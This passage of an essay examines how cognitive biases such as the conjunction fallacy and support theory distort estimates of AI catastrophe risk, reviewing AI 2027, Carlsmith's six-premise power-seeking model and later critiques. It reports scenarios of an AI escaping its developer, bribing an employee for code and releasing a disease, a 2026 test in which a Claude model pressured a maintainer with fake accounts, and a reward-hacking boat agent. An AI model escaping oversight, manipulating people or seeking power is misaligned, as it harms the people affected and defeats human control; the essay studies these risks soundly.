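The average estimate (a geometric mean, which suits numbers of very different sizes) was 0.14% for the diplomatic break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. The second estimate should not be higher than the first, because relations break in every future in which both events happen. Tversky and Kahneman use the term *conjunction fallacy* for judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts.

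Their explanation is that an invasion would be a good reason for a break. People naturally judge how likely the break would be if the invasion happened, and that fairly high probability raises their estimate for the whole sequence. In another of their experiments, which fits this explanation, 58% of students who had not studied statistics thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. The proportion fell to 29% when the age belonged to a different man and so no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

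The Istanbul result has a weakness, because each forecaster saw only one version and so nobody contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low and 0.47% may have been reasonable. The two estimates are inconsistent, but we can't tell from the experiment which is wrong. Similarly, a story about AI that makes a reader more worried may have misled them or taught them something.

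### Is it only a matter of wording?

The best-known example of the fallacy is about Linda, a fictional woman who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. In one version, 85% of 142 students thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, objected that judging a combination more probable than one of its parts need not be an error. Many statisticians define probability as a frequency over many cases, and for them the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller has no meaning. He also noted that the effect largely disappears when people estimate how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. In two such experiments, 22% and 17% of participants gave the combination the higher number. Tversky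 and Kahneman had found a similar drop themselves.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that much of the apparent fallacy comes from the ambiguity of the word "probability". They asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word, as the Linda question uses it, to someone who did not know it. Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical. Someone who takes "probable" to mean "plausible" makes no mistake by choosing the fuller description of Linda. The same ambiguity can affect discussions of AI, where a reader who calls a scenario probable may mean only that it is coherent.

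Misunderstanding the word "probability" cannot be the whole explanation. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice turned up in a series of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die, but it can never appear without the shorter one. The question did not mention probability, yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money bet on the longer sequence.

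Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman then tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in three experiments reported in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Hertwig suspected that people might read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", so he proposed the clearer wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 1,032 people. The table gives people's average estimate of how many women out of 100 would fit each description. Each person judged only one of the three.

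| Experiment | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, with one other group to judge | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, with nothing else to judge | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, with five other groups to rank and judge | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021, with nothing else to judge | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Asking for frequencies did not remove the effect by itself. Hertwig's clearer wording removed it only in the second experiment, which surprised Kahneman. The larger replication of that experiment found the effect even with the clearer wording. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one of several causes, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override their first impression. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, had already denied claiming that frequency questions eliminate all such errors.

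A second fictional character, a rebellious young man called James, produced mixed results in 2001 and no conjunction effect in 2021. So the fallacy is real, but whether it appears depends on the story. Tversky and Kahneman warn that they designed their problems to provoke errors, so the high error rates don't show how common the fallacy is in ordinary life.

### Naming the parts of a risk

A description can also raise an estimate without adding conditions. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. If a description names some of the ways an event could happen, people usually judge the event more probable. In one of the paper's studies, people put the chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other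 natural causes added up to 73%.

Participants might have taken the mention of a cause as a hint that it was important. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's own phone number. The digit was obviously not a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

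Support theory also predicts that spelling out the alternatives to an event lowers people's estimates of its probability. Their estimate for "AI causes human extinction" should rise if the question mentions engineered diseases and automated wars, and fall if it describes several ways people might keep AI under control, even though the actual danger is the same in both cases.

Naming specific examples doesn't always raise an estimate. Wisniewski and his co-authors found that naming atypical examples could lower the estimate for the whole category. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that estimates for the parts could add up to either more or less than the estimate for the whole. A list of AI dangers that includes a silly-sounding one might therefore make readers less worried, even though it adds a possible route to catastrophe.

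People also pay too little attention to what a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in a 1978 study using a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. The full diagram had six named branches, such as battery and ignition problems, and a seventh for "all other problems". People who saw it attributed about 8% of failures to the seventh branch. Another group saw the diagram with three of the named branches removed. To account for the missing branches, this group should have attributed about 47% of failures to "all other problems", but it attributed only 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated the missing causes.

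People have some reason to trust a fault tree, since its designer would normally include the main causes, but nobody knows all the main causes of an AI catastrophe. Someone who studies Barrett and Baum's fault tree for a self-improving system could easily assign too low a probability to disasters the tree doesn't cover, such as a terrorist's use of AI.

### When a list makes a danger seem smaller

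In 2023, Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor reported an apparently opposite result, which they called the *unlikelihood effect*. In one of their 13 experiments, participants read that everyone had a 58% chance of getting an infection from a flea bite. Some also read how much of that total came from each of seven kinds of flea, roughly 8 percentage points per kind. On average, those who saw the breakdown judged infection less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor attributed this to small numbers making people think of the outcome as unlikely.

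Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalyzed the original data in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*. In most of the experiments, most people who saw the breakdown gave answers close to the true total, but a small group gave very low answers that pulled down the average. Ingendahl and colleagues then repeated the flea experiment and asked participants to explain their answers. Some had averaged the seven numbers when they should have added them. The effect was strong among participants who did not mention the 58% in their explanation and absent among those who did.

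People wrote these explanations after answering, so they are imperfect evidence of how they reached their answers. But in further experiments, a memory check, a diagram or practice with the arithmetic could also shrink the effect, and sometimes remove it. Ingendahl and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but comes at least partly from a few people's difficulty with the numbers.

The two findings are compatible. People in the support theory experiments estimated each part themselves and tended to guess too high, while people in the flea experiment were given small numbers, which some combined wrongly. A report that lists ten separate routes to an AI disaster, each with a 1% chance, might reassure a reader who remembers only "1%". Stating the total next to the list can prevent this.

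### Fear and probability

Strong emotion can make people respond to how bad an outcome is and almost ignore how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this *probability neglect*. In a 2001 study that illustrates this, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a painful but harmless electric shock or a $20 penalty, at two levels of probability.

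| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The median amount people would pay to avoid a $20 penalty was 18 times as high when the penalty was nearly certain as when it was unlikely. For an imaginary shock, it was less than one and a half times as high. Emotion may not be the only reason for the difference, because people can multiply $20 by the probability of losing it, but a shock has no set price to multiply.

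If fear of extinction works the same way, someone who has just read a vivid account of it might support the same measures whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%. The measures might be right in both cases, but the reader would not have used the probability to decide.

Fear can also stop people from making an estimate at all. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that part of him had resisted thinking about the subject because it might force him to face moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. People who turn away for this reason may keep assuming the danger is negligible without having assessed it.

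### Two stories about AI

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research and quickly build systems far more capable than people. In one ending, the race between the United States and China continues, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone. In the other, the leading American company slows down and some humans stay in control.

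Kokotajlo and his co-authors compared writing the scenario to a military war game. They argued that writing out a full sequence of events raises questions a writer would otherwise miss, and that specific predictions let others check later who was right. They also invited people to write competing scenarios. They tried to make the story realistic and said it was close to their single most likely course of events. But they also said their median dates for highly capable AI were somewhat later, so a reader who treats 2027 as their central forecast has misunderstood them.

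Ali Farhadi, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told *The New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. A physicist who blogs as Titotal examined the model behind the dates and argued that its result came largely from the assumed shape of a growth curve, for which there was little evidence. However, Kokotajlo had written a similar story in 2021 that correctly anticipated several developments, including American export controls on AI chips. That record is a reason to take the individual predictions seriously, but it is weaker evidence for the extinction ending, which is much further from anything he has been able to check.

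Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, secretly gathers money and helpers, and releases a disease. In the end, no humans are left. Yudkowsky and Soares do not present these events as a prediction. They argue that the ending is much easier to foresee than the path, just as a spectator who can't predict the moves in a chess game can still be sure that a far stronger player will win.

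Scott Alexander, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, criticised the Sable story in a review because its plot depends on a sudden technical breakthrough. The objection matters if gradual progress would give people time to notice and correct problems. The chess comparison has a weakness too, because it works only for readers who already accept that the AI system would be far more capable than humanity and would act against it. Critics of the book mostly dispute those two claims, and the story gives no evidence for either.

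### One story and the class it belongs to

In 2018, it would have seemed extremely unlikely that a coronavirus pandemic would begin in Wuhan in December 2019 and close most of the world's schools by April 2020. A severe pandemic at some point in the following decade was far more likely. Similarly, a reader who finds the Sable story very unlikely has learned little about the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

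Suppose AI could cause extinction in 10,000 equally probable ways. Each would have a probability of one in 100,000 if the total risk were 10%, and one in ten million if it were 0.1%. Both probabilities are so close to zero that nobody could tell them apart by judging how believable a story about one of those ways was.

A better approach is to describe the whole class of outcomes and estimate that. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, do the first half of this. They consider events in which AI is involved and all or almost all humans are killed, and they sort them by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who:

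- nobody
- a state
- an institution, such as a company
- an individual or a small group
- an AI system

Every such event belongs to at least one category, and putting it in the first one that fits avoids counting it twice. Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each category with a story. In the first story, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland because food is no longer profitable, and most people starve. In the second, countries program their drones to retaliate automatically, and small border violations escalate into a world war.

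They wrote the stories for people who respond to warnings about extinction by asking "But how?", and they gave no probabilities. This is a reasonable use of fiction. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but say they are highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability. They also note that scenarios bias judgment in favour of outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. A story about an AI system's successful plot may therefore attract more attention than the many small ways safeguards could fail.

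The classification is complete by definition, so it can't show how probable any category is. It also excludes extinction through falling birth rates and a permanent loss of control that most people survive. If support theory is right, anyone who estimates the five categories separately is likely to get too high a total, so they should compare the sum with a direct estimate of the whole class.

### Turning stories into a loss model

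Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, want to use invented stories to estimate the losses that advanced AI could cause. They worry about what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Their process has three stages, which the participants would repeat:

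1. One team writes detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, including their causes and what might limit the damage.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how often each kind of event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Decision-makers combine the results into an overall picture of the risk.

Each new story moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one, so someone can estimate it. In the simplest version of the model, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event. The number of events and the size of each loss are both random. If they are independent of each other, the expected loss is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss. For example, if underwriters thought that one kind of AI-assisted cyberattack would happen once every 50 years and cost $20 billion on average, the expected loss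 would be $400 million a year.

The idea has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. In 2024, a federal programme asked insurers to consider a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario included the time, the wind speed and the amount of explosive, but insurers only had to estimate what they would lose if the bomb went off. For AI, underwriters would also have to judge how often such events would happen, which is much harder without past claims.

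The conjunction fallacy could do the most damage here. Carpenter and colleagues want rich, detailed stories, and detail makes an event seem too likely. If underwriters overestimated the frequency of the cyberattack by the same factor that separated the two Istanbul estimates, their estimate of the expected loss would rise from $400 million to more than $1.3 billion a year. Keeping the writers and underwriters apart helps, because people may be too fond of their own stories, but the underwriters still have to read them. The underwriters would also need to price the class of events that each story represents, since an event with an exact date and street corner has almost no chance of happening.

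Adding up the results would count the same danger twice where scenarios overlap, and would leave out events that nobody has imagined. A model of financial losses also cannot easily include extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their process cannot remove the deepest uncertainty, but they expect it to limit excessive pessimism because underwriters can give a frightening but implausible story a very low probability. An experiment could test whether underwriters would do this in practice. One group could estimate an event's frequency after reading a full story, and another after reading a one-sentence version of the same event. If the group that read the full story gave a higher estimate, the process would need correcting before anyone relied on its totals.

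### Tests for a reader

A reader can run a similar check alone by removing details from a story. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, an AI system that intends to kill sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AI company, who copies the code of a more powerful system for it. The reader first estimates the probability of the whole story, then estimates it again without the robot and the cash, and once more without the employee, leaving only an AI system that somehow gets the code. The estimate should stay the same or rise each time. If it falls, the reader overestimated the detailed version or underestimated the simpler one. Thinking of other ways to get the code, such as hacking, helps to show which.

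Judging the parts before the combination also helps. In one version of the heart attack question, Tversky and Kahneman first asked how many men were over 55, and the share of people who made the error fell from 65% to 31%.

The next step is to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. For example, the employee might report the bribe, and the company might then shut the system down and tell its competitors what happened. This story is also very improbable, so it is no reason to feel safe. But if reading it halves a reader's estimate for the whole class of catastrophes, that estimate depended more on the last story they read than on evidence.

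The best protection is to write down an estimate for the whole class of outcomes before reading a story about any one of them. Someone who put extinction through AI by 2100 at 2% and wants to say 10% after reading *AI 2027* should be able to name what they learned. Learning that AI companies hope to automate their own research, for instance, could be a good reason to change the number. They should go back to 2% if they can say only that the ending felt real.

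## Estimates that split an AI catastrophe into steps

Some researchers have tried to estimate the probability of a whole class of AI catastrophes by listing the steps that all of them share. Most start from a model that Joseph Carlsmith built while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimated the chance that humanity would permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070.

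### Carlsmith's six premises

The model covers one version of the loss-of-control route, in which people build AI systems whose aims conflict with their own, and the systems gather power because it is useful for almost any aim. Carlsmith defines the resulting existential catastrophe as humanity losing most of its potential for a good future. Many people could survive that, so his figures are not estimates of extinction. They also exclude catastrophes caused by people deliberately misusing AI.

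Carlsmith calls the dangerous systems in his model APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from having power over people.

The table gives each premise a short name. Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true.

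| Premise | What would have to be true by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty | APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
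| Damage | Some systems in use seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters in which one of the premises is false. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note included no new probabilities for the six premises, so it is unclear which ones he had revised.

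Much of the optimism in the original figures came from how Carlsmith expected people to respond to trouble. He thought smaller failures would come first and companies and governments would have strong reasons to fix them, so he gave Damage a probability of only 65%. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would also fall far short of losing control of the world. Even after damage on that scale, he gave humanity a 60% chance of avoiding complete disempowerment.

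He acknowledged that his numbers were rough. When he put low and high estimates into the model, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He felt that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

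Carlsmith warned that his list was open to the multiple-stage fallacy, but also that a very short list can hide how many things have to go wrong. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises also leaves out disasters that could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, an AI system might take over quietly through legal business without first doing a trillion dollars of damage.

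As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises. He again gave Feasibility 65%, then gave Difficulty 35% and the remaining path from deployment to existential catastrophe 20%. The product is 4.6%, which is mildly reassuring because it is close to the 5.1% from the six-premise version. However, Carlsmith admitted that by then he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

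Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, estimated probabilities for the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got an overall probability of 3%, which he later raised to about 4% because he thought he had underestimated Damage. Shah therefore didn't copy Carlsmith's numbers, but their results could still be similar because they share assumptions.

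### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), and got 77%. Most of the remaining chance of survival came from the possibility that advanced AI would arrive later than he expected.

Soares suspected that the multiple-stage fallacy had produced Carlsmith's low estimate of 5%. Giving every premise about 50% produces 12.5% with three premises and 1.6% with six, and Carlsmith's estimate falls between the two. Soares then made quick guesses for the six-premise version and got 69%, eight points below his first answer. He took this as a sign that the extra steps had lowered even his own estimate.

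Carlsmith's numbers don't fit this explanation very well. If a habit of choosing middling probabilities had driven his estimate, halving the number of premises should have made it several times larger, but it fell slightly. The eight-point gap between Soares's own figures is better evidence for the effect, but it is small compared with the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many things to be true. If a prediction says that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, we should split it into parts and multiply their probabilities. He thought the case for an AI catastrophe needed at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives in time, that alignment is a serious problem, and that people fail to solve it. Reasonable people can doubt each of these for different reasons.

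Soares also wanted Carlsmith to write out a chain for survival. In his example, he supposed that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Someone trying just as hard to be moderate could give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival and so a 77.5% chance of disaster.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three conditions. If people had a 50% chance of surviving when one or more were missing, the overall chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to about 61%. Splitting survival into steps can mislead in the same way as splitting disaster into steps, by treating a helpful condition as a necessary one.

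Soares disagreed more fundamentally about how AI development would go. He thought AI was unlikely to pass through a stage where it could do a trillion dollars of damage but could not kill everyone, so there might be no large warning. He also didn't expect people to act on a warning if they got one. As an example, he predicted that governments would not ban risky research on viruses even though Covid-19 had cost trillions of dollars.

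Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling but pointed to nuclear power, where much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had changed what countries were willing to build. He thought an AI system that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. He conceded part of the first point and was considering a higher probability for Disempowerment, because a system that could do a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to go further.

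### What other reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy published reviews by a dozen people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Their estimates ranged from a small fraction of 1% to Soares's 77%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 85% |
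| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Difficulty | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would be able to build APS systems, would want to, and would find safe ones much harder to make. But they thought a catastrophe was far less likely to follow. Their figures for Damage, Disempowerment and Catastrophe multiply to 0.5%, against Carlsmith's 25%. So they and Carlsmith disagree mostly about whether people would contain the problem, and research on how AI systems behave can settle only part of that question.

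The superforecasters put the probability that all six premises are true at 1%, but multiplying their median estimates for the individual premises gives 0.2%. The two figures can differ because the median for each premise can come from a different person. Someone who had only the six medians and multiplied them would understate the group's overall estimate by a factor of five.

A similar problem arises with the original reviewers. Six premises make 15 pairs, and in 13 of them, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability also tended to give the other a higher one. The chance of at least 13 positive results would be 0.4% if each pair were an independent coin toss, but the pairs are not independent because they all come from the same few people answering the same six questions. The analyst who made the calculation also left out one reviewer, filled in some of Soares's answers by splitting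 up his combined probabilities, and told readers to put almost no trust in the result.

Even a solid correlation would show only that people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others, not that the steps themselves have a common cause. The correlation still matters to anyone who combines several people's estimates. If you think Carlsmith and Soares are equally likely to be right, averaging their totals gives 37%, but averaging their answers premise by premise and then multiplying gives 23%. The second method mixes Soares's pessimism about one step with Carlsmith's optimism about the next. Each man's answers reflect a single view of the world, so it is better to multiply each man's answers together before averaging.

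### Ranges instead of single numbers

Carlsmith gave one number for each premise, although he was unsure of all of them. In 2022 an analyst with a background in health economics used ranges instead, taken from a survey of 42 people. The survey questions were modelled on Carlsmith's premises but asked about catastrophe at any date after the invention of advanced AI. Ordinary ways of combining the answers gave a risk of very roughly 10% to 50%. When the analyst treated the spread of answers as uncertainty about each step and combined the full ranges, the "best estimate" fell to 1.6%, and the analysis found that the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3%.

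Nothing had made AI safer. The 1.6% is a typical result, but somebody deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the average, as in the earlier example with three uncertain steps.

Another group rebuilt Carlsmith's model as interactive software and used it to show the difference directly. The group kept his probabilities as midpoints and gradually widened the range around each one. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved. The group also noticed that if survival is the outcome that needs six things to go right, wider ranges make survival look less likely and catastrophe more likely. Greater uncertainty can therefore make catastrophe look less or more likely depending on how the question is phrased, so this method is a poor reason to change one's mind about the danger.

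The software also treated the uncertainties about different premises as independent. If they are positively correlated, as the reviewers' answers suggest they might be, wider ranges should raise the mean.

One of the health economist's conclusions holds up despite these objections. If the risk is probably low but might be very high, it is worth spending more to find out which. Going by the survey, one question to study is whether people could stop a misbehaving AI system that had already gained some resources. The self-described experts mostly agreed with the other respondents, but on this question they put the chance of success at about one in four, while the others put it at about even.

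The order of the steps can affect an estimate as much as the probabilities assigned to them. Carlsmith's premises come in a fixed sequence, but researchers might solve alignment either before or after somebody builds a dangerous system. A version of the model that allowed for both orders lowered the estimated risk by about a third.

### The premises in late 2026

Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. Five years after he made the estimate, the Feasibility and Incentives steps look close to settled.

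AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, a Claude model used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, which takes some grasp of how to influence people. Current systems may not fully meet the definition of an APS system, especially when it comes to long plans in the physical world, but there are 44 years left, so the probability of Feasibility should be near 1.

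Carlsmith doubted the Incentives premise mainly because collections of specialised programs might do most of the useful work. Companies now compete to sell general-purpose agents that plan and act, so the probability of this premise should also be near 1.

| Change to the 2021 figures | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Feasibility set to 100% | 7.9% |
| Feasibility and Incentives set to 100% | 9.9% |
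| The same, with Difficulty raised from 40% to 60% | 14.8% |
| The same, with Difficulty lowered from 40% to 20% | 4.9% |

Setting the two premises to 100% almost doubles the estimate and raises Soares's six-premise figure from 69% to 81%. Neither figure then includes any chance that advanced AI proves impossible, and the two remain about as far apart as before.

Carlsmith's other four probabilities were averages over all the dates when APS systems might first become possible, and these systems turned out to be possible early, so the 9.9% is not an up-to-date version of his estimate. Early arrival leaves less time to work on alignment, and Soares had told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if such systems came after 2070. On the other hand, capabilities have grown through a long series of weaker models that researchers could study, and Carlsmith thought gradual progress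 would make it easier to correct mistakes. Someone who learns that a step has happened has to reconsider the later ones, and the last two rows of the table show that a new estimate for Difficulty could add to the increase or cancel it.

The evidence on Difficulty has grown but is not decisive. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found many cases of systems that followed their instructions literally but not as intended. In a boat-racing game, for example, an AI agent kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. The review found much less evidence that systems learn the wrong goal in training and pursue it later. There were no public examples of an AI system seeking power because its goals were misaligned, and the argument that future systems would do so was mainly theoretical.

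The break-ins of 2026 are closer to what was missing, although the models were carrying out assigned tasks and showed no lasting aim of their own. The incidents make it harder to argue that AI systems with dangerous tendencies would never look attractive enough to use. We can't tell from them whether companies could remove those tendencies with a few more years of work, which is a large part of what Difficulty covers.

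The remaining steps are untested. No AI system has done anything close to $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, and nobody has seen how governments would react if one did. Whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on values. The superforecasters put the probability that it would be at only 40%, perhaps because some of them thought people could live well under AI systems that held power.

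Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine this later part of the chain most closely. They follow a hazard through seven stages:

1. An AI system, or people using one, start a dangerous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation follows.
6. Survivors cannot preserve or rebuild what they need.
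7. The outcome is extinction or another permanent loss.

They argue that each transition needs separate evidence. A prediction of extinction needs especially strong evidence, because people live in many places under very different conditions, and some groups might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability and object to multiplying a standard list of factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, because the factors matter differently on different routes. A person with harmful aims can do great damage with an AI system that has little autonomy. Humanity could also lose power without any sudden disaster, by handing over one decision after another until it had no realistic way to take them back. That route skips several of the seven stages, as well as Carlsmith's trillion dollars of damage.

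### A dispute that the numbers did not settle

Bentham's Bulldog revived the argument with a five-step estimate of 2.6%, but saw an important difference between this estimate and Silver's forecast about Trump. A candidate who has won the early contests will probably win the later ones, but if alignment has failed, people might still notice the danger and shut the systems down.

Harms replied that Bentham's Bulldog had still committed the fallacy, partly by missing other routes to disaster. Several of these involve AI systems that mostly work as intended. Even if most highly capable systems were safe, one dangerous system might hold humanity hostage with a weapon the others could not defend against. People might also give up power gradually to keep pace with competitors.

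Part of the dispute was about what one step meant. Bentham's Bulldog had given a 70% chance that enough "RLHF" would prevent catastrophic misalignment. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model by rewarding answers that people prefer. Harms criticized this estimate at length, arguing that RLHF teaches a model to please people even when they are wrong. A reader then suggested that the blogger had probably meant ordinary alignment methods in general, and Harms conceded that, if so, much of the argument about RLHF might fail.

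The confusion over what "RLHF" means also affects the next step in the chain, a 70% chance that more sophisticated methods would work if ordinary training failed. Many other methods remain to try if "RLHF" means one technique, but fewer remain if it means everything companies now do, and the failure of all of those would be much more worrying. The 30% chance of failure at the second step is therefore harder to defend under the broader reading.

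Another step depends on what people decide to do. The 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent AI included the possibility of a worldwide ban. Harms, who favours such a ban, called it a mistake to feel safer because humanity might stop. A forecaster has to include that possibility, but a government deciding whether to support a ban should ask how dangerous the technology would be without one. Leaving out the chance of a ban raises Bentham's Bulldog's estimate only from 2.6% to 2.9%, but it would more than triple the estimate of someone who thought a ban was 70% likely.

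Bentham's Bulldog and Harms agree on more than their argument suggests. Bentham's Bulldog called a 2.6% risk insanely high, thought readers were more likely to die from misaligned AI than in a car accident, and urged people to work on alignment. Harms praised that part of the review. They mainly disagree about whether present-day models are already aligned or only look friendly because they are too weak to do serious harm. Splitting the forecast into steps did little to resolve this.

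### Misuse and the steps that can be measured

When people use AI to cause harm, the human steps are familiar. Someone has to want to cause the harm, acquire what they need, carry out the practical work, and overcome any defences. Researchers can test how much AI helps with some of these steps, but they can't yet run comparable tests for disempowerment.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI and human-caused epidemics, the median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. Over ten years, the risks are about 3% and 14%. The threshold of 100,000 deaths is far below a tenth of humanity, so 1.5% is not an estimate of the yearly risk of catastrophe. The fivefold increase is the experts' judgement of how AI capabilities would affect the whole chain of events, and nobody has measured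 that effect.

Hong and colleagues (2026) measured one step in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In their randomised trial, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models and some without. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks.

Suppose that a chain has four steps with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 5% and 50%, so that an attempt succeeds one time in 2,000. If AI doubles the probability of any one step and changes nothing else, it doubles the probability of the whole chain. If AI doesn't change a step's probability, that step gives no reason to raise the total. The trial is therefore evidence against the idea that AI models available in mid-2025 greatly increased the danger by making beginners competent in a laboratory. It doesn't show how dangerous beginners were in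 the first place, or whether AI increases the number of people who try.

There could also be a real difference even though the trial found "no significant difference". If 5% of novices would finish without AI and 10% with it, a trial that split 153 people evenly would usually miss that doubling, because it would be comparing about four successes with about eight. The models tested are also well over a year old now, and a test of today's models could come out differently. So could a test of trained biologists, who may need help with different steps.

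The experts' fivefold increase and the trial are therefore compatible, but together they suggest asking anyone who forecasts this risk how much of an AI model's excellent performance on written questions carries over to a person doing hands-on work. A forecaster who assumed that nearly all of it does should probably lower their estimate after the trial, at least for beginners.

There is more data on cyberattacks because they happen constantly. FAIR, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, splits the expected loss into the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the cost of a successful attack. If an organisation faces 200 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and a successful attack costs $5 million on average, its expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI tripled the attempts and doubled the success rate, the expected loss would rise to $120 million, even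 though neither change looks dramatic alone.

An attempt is itself a chain of steps. The next table uses invented success rates for a four-stage attack to show the effect of two different improvements.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 90% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 7.2% |
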